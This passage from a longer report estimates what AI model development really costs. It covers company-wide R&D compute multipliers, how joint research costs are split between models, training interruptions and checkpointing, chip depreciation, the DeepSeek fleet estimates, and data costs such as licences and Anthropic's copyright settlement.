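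Leaving out the whole Hailuo family lowers the final-run share from 22.6 to 12.2 percent (90 percent interval: 6.4 to 23.5 percent) and raises the multiplier to about 8, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu point out that this understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the research behind them in the R&D total. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute equaled its share of revenue, the final-run share for the other models would be about 18 percent and the multiplier about 5.5.

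Sources also disagree on MiniMax's spending total. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025. A separate breakdown of company spending by Epoch AI, which cites page numbers in MiniMax's prospectus, gives $142 million for only the last three of those quarters. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in late 2024. If the three-quarter figure is correct, adding the missing quarter at the same average rate would raise the multiplier from 4.4 to 5.9.

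For Z.ai, the total covers only the fees it paid to outside computing services. The company also owns and leases some hardware, and its prospectus doesn't report how much of its spending on that hardware went to research. Its actual R&D total is higher, and so is the multiplier. However, the multipliers for all three companies could be too high because Denain and Wu left out any model that a company served to customers without releasing it publicly. They expect the effect to be small, since such models were probably light adaptations of released ones.

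MiniMax and Z.ai are both much smaller than OpenAI and some way behind it technically, yet one has nearly twice the headline multiplier of the other. A gap that large in a sample of only three companies is a good reason not to treat any of the multipliers as typical.

### The company accounts of 2026

More spending figures have come out since that comparison. The most detailed are in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A company files this document with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

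Anthropic's expense for "compute and infrastructure" was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third quarter added $9.863 billion. That brought the nine-month total to $18.808 billion, compared with $4.381 billion a year earlier, as Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, reports from the amended filing. Sacra also notes that the expense includes more than the cost of serving customers. An analyst has to subtract that serving cost before using the total in the top-down formula.

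Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion for the first half of the year went to research and development, and "less than a third" went to serving customers. Downing attributes the split to the filing but also calls the serving share "estimated", so it is unclear whether Anthropic published the fraction or someone else calculated it from other figures. For now, it is safer to treat the fraction as a reported estimate than as an audited number.

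If the fraction is right and everything else was research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion or more on R&D compute in six months. The multiplier would then be 4 if the final runs for the matching half-year of releases cost about $1.5 billion, and 10 if they cost $600 million. Anthropic may well have spent either amount. The filing gives the size of the R&D budget, but calculating the multiplier would also require estimates for the final runs of Anthropic's 2026 models.

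An older estimate, for 2025, puts research at a somewhat lower share of Anthropic's computing costs. Epoch AI took $4.1 billion for training from a report in The Information and calculated $2.7 billion for inference from the company's reported profit margin, which makes research 60 percent of the total. The filing supports the $6.8 billion total reasonably well, but this check doesn't extend to the split. Computing cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and the ratio of revenue to compute in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) implies about $3 billion for the fourth quarter, or about $7.4 billion for the year. By the same breakdown, research took 79 percent of computing costs at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai, so an analyst can't safely apply one company's fraction to another.

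High prices for short-term computing can also distort estimates. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose to 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). About half of the quarter's expense, $5.0 billion, was for computing under short-term commitments. According to the amended filing, this computing cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An analyst who priced Anthropic's final runs at an ordinary rental rate and compared the result with this spending would get too high a multiplier, because part of the gap would reflect only the higher price of the chips.

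OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are less detailed. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, of which OpenAI paid $10.59 billion to Microsoft. Zitron believes this payment was most likely for training models, and TechSpot reads the figures similarly. Testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, indirectly supports this reading. According to Epoch AI, he said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, which implies nearly $17 billion for 2025. That is close to the $16.6 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft in total when a further $6.05 billion recorded as "cost of revenue" is included. The payments were therefore probably mostly for computing, which would mean that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute roughly doubled from $5 billion in 2024.

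To get a multiplier of 4 from $10.59 billion, OpenAI would have had to spend about $2.6 billion on the final runs of the matching year's models. That is more than five times the estimate for Grok 4, which was among the most expensive runs of 2025, so OpenAI's multiplier for that year was probably still well above 4.

### One model or the whole company

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a single model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run, which puts the final run's share at 25 to 83 percent. All three companies in the comparison are below 25 percent. This is partly because the top-down method starts from a company's R&D total, which includes work that never contributes to any release, while Cottier and colleagues were estimating only the computing behind one model.

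Suppose a company spends $100 million on a model's final training run, $100 million on experiments for that model and $300 million on a line of research it later abandons. The multiplier on the cost of the final run is 2 for the model and 5 for the company. Both numbers are correct, and the abandoned research is a real cost of being a company that can produce such models. But it would be misleading to say that this model cost $500 million to develop.

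Abandoned research is easy to classify, but research that helps several released models is harder because it is a joint cost. The company pays for it once, and no fact about the research determines how much of the cost belongs to each model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a better training algorithm and uses it first for model A, whose final run costs $50 million, and then for model B, whose final run costs $150 million. The $100 million could defensibly be divided between the two models in several ways.

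| Rule | Charged to A | Charged to B | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the final runs | $25 million | $75 million | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Equal shares | $50 million | $50 million | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| All to the first model that needs it | $100 million | $0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| What each model would have needed on its own | $100 million | $100 million | 3.0 | 1.7 |

The rules suit different purposes. Charging all the research to A gives the correct additional cost of making B once A exists. The last rule is suitable for estimating the cost of building only one of the models, but it charges a total of $200 million for $100 million of research, so adding up its charges would overstate the company's costs. The main strength of the top-down method is that it doesn't require dividing research costs between models. The multiplier for the whole company is ($50 million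 + $150 million + $100 million) ÷ $200 million = 1.5 under any rule.

The strength disappears when someone applies a company's multiplier to one of its models, because that is the same as using the proportional rule. Multiplying the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run by OpenAI's multiplier of 10.4 gives about $4.1 billion, or four fifths of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that the o-series models needed only 1 to 30 percent as much training compute as the models they build on. Even at the top of that range, the proportional rule would assign only about $130 million to an o-series model based on GPT-4o. Training models to reason was new to OpenAI then, and it seems unlikely that GPT-4.5 was responsible for so much more of the research.

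Amortisation shares joint costs over time. OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over several years, in effect treating some of its 2024 research as a cost of later models. Epoch AI reversed this to find out what the company bought in 2024. This is the right way to measure a year's spending, but it assigns the cost of the research to 2024, when many of the models that would benefit from it didn't yet exist.

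### Growing budgets

This mismatch would matter little if a company's budget were constant. Each year's total would include research for future models, but it would leave out a similar amount of earlier research that had contributed to that year's releases. AI companies' budgets are growing too fast for the two amounts to balance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute is growing 4 times per year at Anthropic, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and 3 times per year at OpenAI.

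Z.ai is an extreme case. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, $183 million of the $216 million in Denain and Wu's comparison was spent in the first half of 2025, leaving $33 million for the second half of 2024. The company's spending therefore grew more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. Much of the later money may have gone into models released after the comparison ends in September 2025. The final runs for those models would then count as other R&D compute and raise the multiplier.

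A simple correction gives an idea of the size of the effect. If research spending grows by a factor *g* each year, and research on average pays off *d* years later than the method assumes, then the spending in the chosen year is too high by a factor of

> g^d

The assumed delay of one quarter is fairly realistic for a final run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's run probably ended in September 2024, about five months before the release. Basic research surely takes longer to reach a product. With growth of 3 times per year, an extra delay of half a year would divide OpenAI's other research computing by √3, or about 1.7. That would lower it from $9.40 to $5.40 per dollar of final runs, and the multiplier from 10.4 to 6.4. The half-year is only an illustration, since OpenAI hasn't published how long its research takes to reach a product.

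The uncorrected figure is still valid despite the growth in spending. OpenAI had to pay for about $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024, and a competitor trying to keep up over several generations of models would face the same growing bill. The corrected figure is closer to the cost of the models OpenAI had released.

### Spending and FLOP

All of these multipliers compare amounts of money. They would be lower in FLOP, as Olmo 3's probably would be, because experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs. Denain and Wu put this down to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If both kinds of work pay the same price per GPU-hour on the same chips,

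> FLOP multiplier = 1 + (spending multiplier − 1) × (utilisation in other research ÷ utilisation in final runs)

Denain and Wu don't give a utilisation figure for research. If research utilisation is half that of final runs, OpenAI's multiplier falls from 10.4 to 5.7, Z.ai's from 8.1 to 4.6 and MiniMax's from 4.4 to 2.7. Correcting for growth as well lowers OpenAI's to 3.7, within the range of 1.2 to 4. So the company figures don't rule out that range as an estimate of the FLOP behind a single model, even though they are far above it as estimates of spending.

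Cottier and colleagues' use of the range is open to doubt, because their evidence included a FLOP count for the GPT-3 family, but they multiplied the cost of final runs in dollars. If the right FLOP multiplier for GPT-4 is 2.2, and its experiments ran at half the utilisation of the final run, the same formula gives a spending multiplier of 3.4. The hardware and energy behind GPT-4 would then have cost about $136 million instead of $90 million.

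## Hardware failures, idle chips and the upkeep of computing clusters

AI companies pay for many hours of chip time that don't advance any model's training. Chips sit idle while engineers replace a broken machine or until the next job starts, and after a crash they have to repeat the lost work. Companies also pay to power, cool and repair the chips. Estimates for a training run often include some of these costs already, so an analyst who adds a general allowance for "infrastructure" can easily count them twice.

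### How one fault stops thousands of chips

The chips in a training run exchange results after every step, and none can start the next step until all have finished. If one chip fails, the rest normally stop too. Software or an engineer then has to find the faulty machine, swap in a healthy one and restart the run from the last checkpoint. The company loses the time spent saving checkpoints, the work done since the last one, and the time the restart takes.

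Meta published unusually detailed figures for the largest version of its Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 H100s, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of them. Meta also stopped the run 47 times on purpose, for example to upgrade firmware.

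Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a crash but takes up more time itself. Suppose a checkpoint takes time *d* to save, the run saves one every *T*, and failures come every *M* on average. Saving takes up *d*/*T* of the run. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys *T*/2 of work once every *M*:

> share of time lost ≈ d ÷ T + T ÷ 2M

This is smallest when the two terms are equal:

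> best interval = √(2dM)
>
> share lost at the best interval = √(2d ÷ M)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule. For Llama 3, *M* is about 186 minutes. If a checkpoint takes one minute to save, the best interval is about 19 minutes, and the run loses 5 percent of its time to saving and another 5 percent to repeated work. Restarts would take a further 5 percent if each lasted ten minutes.

Meta did better than this, reporting that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went into useful training. If that holds for the whole 54 days, the 466 interruptions took up less than 17 minutes each on average, including repeated work and time spent saving. Checkpoints that took ten seconds each would have used about 4 percent of the elapsed time, leaving room for restarts of around ten minutes.

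The exact interval between checkpoints has a fairly small effect on lost time. Lablup (2026), in *From Detection to Recovery*, measured both inputs to the formula on a Korean cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 480 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. A checkpoint took about 18 seconds during most of pre-training, and abnormal stops came every 56 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes and lost 2.2 percent of the time instead of 1.3 percent. Restarts were the more obvious target for improvement, since loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average.

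ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, saves checkpoints by copying the model's state to other machines in the background while training continues. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that saving after every step slowed training by less than 0.9 percent. With checkpoints this frequent, a crash destroys very little work, and most of the remaining loss comes from finding the fault and restarting.

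### Failure rates and effective training time

A run that needs a given number of GPU-hours should have about as many failures on 16,000 chips as on 8,000, but each failure on the larger cluster stops twice as many chips. By the formulas above, doubling the cluster halves *M*, which doubles the share of time lost to restarts and multiplies the checkpoint loss by √2.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and their colleagues at Meta tested this relationship on two research clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), they find 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on the larger cluster and 2.3 on the smaller. A server here holds eight GPUs. From the higher rate they project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes on 131,072. (They also give 7.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs, which doesn't fit. The same rate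 implies about 29 hours.)

Rates per GPU-hour make it possible to compare runs of different sizes. Detailed figures are available for two more recent runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. The American start-up Reflection trained its open model Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks for an older run, OPT-175B.

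| Run | GPUs | Interruptions per million GPU-hours | Hours between interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 992 | over 120 | under 8.4 | not given |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 20 | 3.1 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, dense model, 2025 | 9,600 | 8 | 12 | up to 97% |
| Solar Open, 2025 | 480 | 37 | 56 | not given |
| Meta, 2026 | about 32,000 | 12 | 2.6 | 95–97% |
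| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 | 35 | 4.7 | 77% |

The definitions differ a little. The Llama 3 count leaves out planned stops, for instance, while ByteDance's includes restarts to change the code. ByteDance's 97 percent is also a plateau the run reached, so its average over the full three months may have been lower. Even so, the range is wide, and the size of the run doesn't explain it, since Meta's run was the largest in the table and lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time.

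Beam's result has more to do with how long each interruption lasted. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the run's 21.9 days. Excluding that time, downtime and repeated work averaged about 47 minutes for each of the 103 recoveries, nearly three times the upper limit for Llama 3. The chips then took a median of 50 minutes to get back to 95 percent of their usual speed, and the 77 percent figure doesn't include this slowdown. Near the end, Reflection relaunched the run with better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule, and effective training time for the last fifth of the steps rose to 92.3 percent. A company training on new hardware for the first time should probably expect an average closer to Beam's than to Meta's.

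A developer that uses 97 percent of its chip time productively pays for 3 percent more time than it uses, compared with 30 percent more if it uses only 77 percent productively.

### Clusters of 100,000 chips

Salpekar and colleagues argue that the usual method stops working well somewhere above 32,000 GPUs. At 98,000 GPUs, a restart takes about ten minutes even with spare machines available. Setting up the connections between chips takes 200 seconds, compared with 17 on 16,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. If each restart takes ten minutes, that leaves eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 percent. That figure includes time spent repeating work lost since the last checkpoint.

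Their solution is to divide the cluster into 12 groups, each holding a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its own group restarts, and the other 11 carry on. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, one failure and recovery stopped the whole cluster for about three minutes instead of ten. During the other seven minutes of the repair, 11/12 of the cluster keeps working:

> (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80 percent

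(The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, but its answer of 80 percent is right.)

Both percentages depend heavily on the figure of 18 minutes between failures, which Salpekar and colleagues call an estimate in one place and production data in another. They measured 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day on 32,000 GPUs. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would have a failure every 50 minutes. A failure every 18 minutes would require a rate nearly three times as high, close to what Kokolis and colleagues found on the older research cluster. With 50 minutes between failures, the ordinary method would achieve 80 percent and the new one about 93 percent. Larger clusters may well fail more often per chip than smaller ones, but 44 percent is better read as a pessimistic case than as typical of training at that scale.

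### Slow, spare and waiting chips

Some faulty machines keep running but slow down, and because the machines work in lockstep, a single slow one can hold back the whole job. This lowers utilisation but not effective training time, since the run is still making progress. Lablup cites a study of production clusters in which slow workers wasted 10.4 percent of all GPU-hours, mostly because the software divided the work unevenly. Llama 3's training speed also varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day as midday heat changed the chips' clock speeds.

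Operators also keep spare machines so that a run can restart without waiting for a repair. ByteDance's rule is to have enough spares to cover 99 percent of cases, which comes to four for a job on 1,024 machines. The Solar Open cluster had three spares for 60 machines, and Reflection held back eight GPUs in every rack of 72. Reflection ran lower-priority work on its spares until the main job needed them, so charging all of them to Beam would overstate Beam's cost.

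On shared clusters, chips also stand idle between jobs. Kokolis and colleagues report average utilisation of 83 and 85 percent on two clusters, even though both had more work than they could handle. At 83 percent, the owner pays for about 1.2 hours of chip time for every hour used. Large jobs make the problem worse for other users when they fail and restart. One 1,024-GPU job restarted 35 times after failures, interrupting 548 smaller jobs by taking over their machines.

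When a training run is interrupted, the cost of waiting to restart it depends on whether someone else uses the chips in the meantime. The Salamandra language models were trained on a new public supercomputer. After the cluster opened to other users, each interrupted run had to queue until enough machines were free, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). That delayed the project, but other people were using the chips, so the models' cost shouldn't include the wait. A company that reserves a cluster for a single run has to pay for the chips while they sit idle.

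"Utilisation" has at least three meanings in this literature, and confusing them can produce large errors. Kokolis and colleagues use it for how fully jobs occupy a cluster. Monitoring software usually reports the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, which stayed above 99 percent during stable training of Solar Open. The formula for converting FLOP to GPU-hours needs a third measure, the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chips achieve, and neither of the others can replace it. For Beam, that share was 21 percent even when nothing was going wrong.

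### Upkeep

A training cluster needs storage, networks and staff as well as chips. The data on Solar Open's storage system grew from 450 to 963 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. The cluster had separate networks for communication between chips, storage and management. A storage bottleneck appeared only when all 60 training machines ran at once, and engineers from several companies had to work together to diagnose it. Reflection kept staff on call in shifts throughout its runs. Meta automated most of this work for Llama 3 and needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days.

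Some faults take a disproportionate amount of labour to diagnose. A chip can return wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. At Meta, 37 interruptions from corrupted data and other numerical errors came from only seven machines, but some investigations lasted several days. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible for such an error.

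Upkeep is small compared with the price of the hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, running a one-gigawatt data centre for a year costs about 2 percent of what the owner spends up front.

### When an estimate already includes these costs

Interruptions add GPU-hours and upkeep raises the cost of each hour, so an analyst has to check the two separately.

As with diverged runs, GPU-hours measured by the clock include the time lost to failures and idle chips. GPU-hours calculated from FLOP include it only if the utilisation figure is an average over the whole period. Rental prices already cover power, upkeep and depreciation, while the amortised method leaves out most upkeep. The separate estimate of staff costs by Cottier and colleagues doesn't cover the missing upkeep, because it excludes operations staff and data-centre employees.

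| Cost | Clock hours × rent | FLOP-based hours at steady utilisation × rent | Clock hours × amortised hardware and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts and repeated work | included | missing | included |
| Power and cooling | included | included | included |
| Repairs, building, operating staff | included | included | missing |
| Spare machines held for the run | only if in the count | missing | only if in the count |
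| Idle time between runs | missing | missing | missing |

Beam shows how large the error in the second column can be. The model uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the steady utilisation of 21 percent, and the peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second that Reflection uses, the formula gives 2.0 million GPU-hours. Measured by elapsed time, the run took 3.2 million GPU-hours, or 3.0 million without the time when the cluster was doing something else. The estimate is a third below the 3.0 million. Reflection also gives an average utilisation of 18 percent, which allows for the slow recovery after each restart, but using it raises the estimate only to 2.3 million. Матching the 3.0 million would take a utilisation of about 14 percent, just below the 15 to 35 percent that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training.

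A developer's published GPU-hours may be calculated from a training rate instead of measured. DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training V3 is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by its stated rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion. If that rate describes uninterrupted training, the total leaves out time lost to interruptions. If effective training took up 90 percent of the total time, the actual total would be nearly 3 million.

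Double counting usually happens when hardware or upkeep costs are added to an hourly price that already includes them. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the hardware's total cost of ownership among the things missing from DeepSeek's $5.576 million estimate. But DeepSeek priced each chip-hour at a market rent of $2, and a provider has to pay for its hardware and upkeep out of that rent. The estimate instead omits the cost of all the hours when DeepSeek's chips were doing other work or sitting idle.

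### Owned and reserved chips

For a company that owns its chips, the hourly cost of a chip depends on how long the company expects it to last. If an H100 costs $60,000, including its share of the server and network, spreading that cost evenly over three years of constant use gives $2.28 an hour. Spreading it over six years gives $1.14. Assuming six years instead of three therefore halves the estimated hardware cost of a training run, although the company paid the same amount for the hardware.

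Investors disagree about how long GPUs last. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* describes an accusation that companies are "gaming" their accounts by assuming that GPUs last longer than they will. It also quotes Stephen Balaban, a co-founder of the GPU rental company Lambda, who calls claims of a three- or five-year lifetime "completely false". Balaban has an obvious interest in the answer, and admits that strong demand is part of why old chips still rent well. Chips can lose their value long before they break if newer ones do the same work for less. Cottier and colleagues leave hardware failures out of their depreciation rate because they judged the effect to be small compared with this loss of value.

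Borrowing adds another cost that the amortised method leaves out. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The largest part of the debt, $24 billion, carries interest of 5.75 percent, and another $4.5 billion carries 8.5 percent. Once fully drawn, those two parts alone would cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest. If the chips bought with that money lose 28 percent of their value in the first year, as the amortised method assumes, the interest would add more than a fifth to that year's depreciation.

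A company that reserves chips on a long contract takes on much of the same risk as an owner, because it generally has to pay whether or not it uses them. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The contracts starting in 2026 and 2027 make up $417 billion of this and last one to 20 years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's current spending at close to $40 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 14 years of spending at that rate. Forlini doesn't say how much of the total Anthropic could cancel.

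Most of the money in these commitments will pay for computing in later years, much of it to serve customers, so the commitments aren't the cost of any model that exists today. They do affect the cost of an extra experiment. If a company has already paid for a chip that would otherwise stand idle, running something on it costs little more than the electricity, and perhaps nothing if the contract covers power too. If other teams are waiting for the same chip, the cost is the value of what they could have done with it. An average price per GPU-hour is the right basis for dividing up the total bill, but it is a poor measure of what an extra experiment costs in either case.

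### The price of DeepSeek's fleet

Patel and colleagues made the best-known attempt to correct DeepSeek's training-run figure by estimating the cost of all the company's hardware. They put its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believe DeepSeek has access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. These are an outside firm's estimates, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed them.

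The $1.6 billion fleet wasn't for V3 alone, so comparing its price with DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million doesn't show that V3 cost nearly 300 times as much as the company said. DeepSeek shares the fleet with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two use it for trading, research, training and serving customers. V3's final run occupied 2,048 of the chips for about two months. The rest were available for other work during that time, and the whole fleet remained available afterwards.

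It would be fairer to assign V3 a share of the costs based on the GPU-hours it used. 50,000 GPUs provide 438 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final run took 2.788 million, or 0.6 percent. The article doesn't give a period for the $944 million operating cost, but it probably covers several years, because electricity for a fleet this size would cost about $60 million a year (assuming 1.4 kilowatts per GPU with cooling, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour). If the servers last four years and the operating cost covers the same period, each GPU-hour costs $1.45 and the final run about $4 million. If the $944 million is for a single year, the run costs about $8.6 million.

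DeepSeek's own figure lies between the two. Patel and colleagues are right that the company must have spent far more than $6 million to be able to build V3, but their fleet estimate is no reason to think DeepSeek's figure for the final run was badly wrong. The calculation assumes that every chip is equally valuable and always in use. If the fleet were idle half the time, V3's share would double to between $8 million and $17 million, about 1 percent of what the servers cost.

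## Collecting, buying, labelling and generating data

A training-run estimate covers the computing used for training, but not the cost of the data. The omission was minor for early language models because most of their text came free from the web. Developers now also pay publishers, experts and specialist suppliers, and they use chips to clean text and generate more of it.

| Cost | Mostly | When the developer pays | In a training-run estimate? | In company R&D compute? |
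|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling and storing web text | money, labour | once, plus updates | no | partly |
| Filtering and removing duplicates | compute, labour | once per version of the dataset | no | probably |
| Licences | money | usually per year, for all models | no | no |
| Copyright settlements | money | after the event | no | no |
| Expert answers and preference labels | labour | once per batch | no | no |
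| Tasks and simulated environments | labour | once, then reused | no | no |
| Synthetic data | compute | once per batch | no | yes |

The last column is relevant to estimates that start from a company-wide multiplier. Denain and Wu count synthetic data as R&D compute outside the final run, so adding its cost to a total based on their multipliers would count it twice. Those multipliers don't cover licences and labelling, so these costs could be added without double counting.

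### Web text

A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of such pages. Storing the finished text is also cheap. At four bytes each, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take up about 59 terabytes, which would cost roughly $1,500 a month to store at a cloud price of $25 per terabyte per month. Even a raw crawl a hundred times larger would cost only about $150,000 a month.

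Much of a raw crawl is menus, spam or copies of other pages. Developers remove the worst of it with simple rules, delete duplicates, and often use a small model to score what is left. Scoring takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 million parameters would need 2 × 10²² FLOP to score 100 trillion tokens, or 0.6 percent of the compute for V3's pre-training. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 42 percent, so it makes sense to score a sample with the large model and train a small one to reproduce those scores.

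Choosing the filters can cost far more than applying them, because it takes experiments like those on Olmo 3's data mix. The count of development compute already includes those experiments, so adding them as a data cost would count them twice.

### The unpaid labour behind the text

Web text is cheap because developers rarely pay the people who wrote it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, put a price on that work. They used its replacement cost, meaning what a developer would have to pay people to write the same amount of text from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with virtually no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

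> $3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021 per word

Under these two assumptions, both deliberately low, a novel would cost $150 to write. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 at the same rate, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

Kandpal and Raffel applied the rate to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the results with training costs calculated by the method of Cottier and colleagues. For every model, writing the data would have cost at least ten times as much as training. Their summary gives a range of 10 to 1,000 times, which includes GPT-4's ratio of 300 but not DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 6,000. If a token averages three quarters of a word, V3's text would cost about $24 billion, or 4,300 times DeepSeek's own figure for the final training run. Counting every token as a whole word gives a ratio of 5,700, closer to the published one.

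No developer has paid anything like these sums. Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge this, since they argue that developers *should* pay the writers. Adding the implied $12 billion to the cost of GPT-4 would overstate what OpenAI spent.

Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the price of an equally useful dataset, but they calculate the price of an equally large one. A developer that had to pay by the word would buy less text and could train on it repeatedly. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training on the same data four times did little harm, and doing that could cut the cost of the data by up to three quarters. Even with the full reduction, GPT-4's ratio would be 75. Allowing for quality would raise the ratio again, since the real *Britannica* cost nearly 400 times their estimate.

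It also doesn't make sense to add the figures for different models together. Much of the same web text presumably went into many of the 64 models, and its authors wrote it only once. Most of them were writing for some other purpose, so training data was at most a by-product of their work.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss several objections to compensation. An engineer who learns from a free blog post and gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share, and training on copyrighted text may count as fair use under American law. Compulsory payment could also leave only the richest companies able to develop models. Of the ten companies they examined, three would owe more than a year's revenue for a single dataset, even at $3.85 an hour. These objections concern what developers owe, so they don't affect the calculation, which is a reasonable guide to how much developers gain from free text.

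### Licences

Some owners of text, images and video do get paid. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected 24 publicly reported deals and datasets from 2020 to 2025. These are some of the prices:

| Seller and buyer | Material | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | news articles and archives | over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit, Google | users' posts | about $60 million a year |
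| New York Times, Amazon | news, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith, OpenAI | magazines | at least $16 million a year |
| Shutterstock, several developers | stock images and video | $25–30 million per deal |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | non-fiction books | $5,000 per title |
| Freepik, AI companies | 200 million images | 2–4 cents per image |
| Independent video makers, AI companies | unpublished footage | $1–4 per minute |

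The News Corp and Dotdash Meredith deals together cost OpenAI about $66 million a year, about a seventh of the estimated $480 million cost of its final training runs in 2024. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for using its models, and those credits may cost OpenAI less than their face value.

Adding up the full collection of deals wouldn't give an industry total, because it includes Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49 percent of the data supplier Scale AI, Salesforce's takeover of a software company, and the entire annual revenue of a satellite-imaging firm, and because many other deals are private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain that a buyer can't judge a dataset without seeing it, but could copy it once they have, so the two sides negotiate each price separately.

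Prices for small, carefully edited collections are also a poor guide to the cost of a whole training set. If a HarperCollins title has 70,000 words, Microsoft paid about 7 cents a word, more than 30 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate. At that price, V3's training text would cost nearly $800 billion.

Most of the large licences run for a set period, during which the buyer can use the material in any model it trains and in its products. Use in products is becoming more important. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Yahoo recently became the first company to take out a new collective licence, which sets payments partly by how much of a publisher's content goes into AI answers (Deck, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective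 AI content licensing model*, 2026). Fees like these are a cost of running a model and should not be included in its development cost.

The same may be true of Anthropic's first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) links the deal to election night, which suggests Anthropic wanted current news for Claude's answers more than text for training.

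### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The largest copyright bill so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit over its use of pirated books. A federal judge approved the settlement in July 2026, and it comes to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 titles, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic is paying in four instalments from October 2025 to September 2027. Several appeals have followed the approval.

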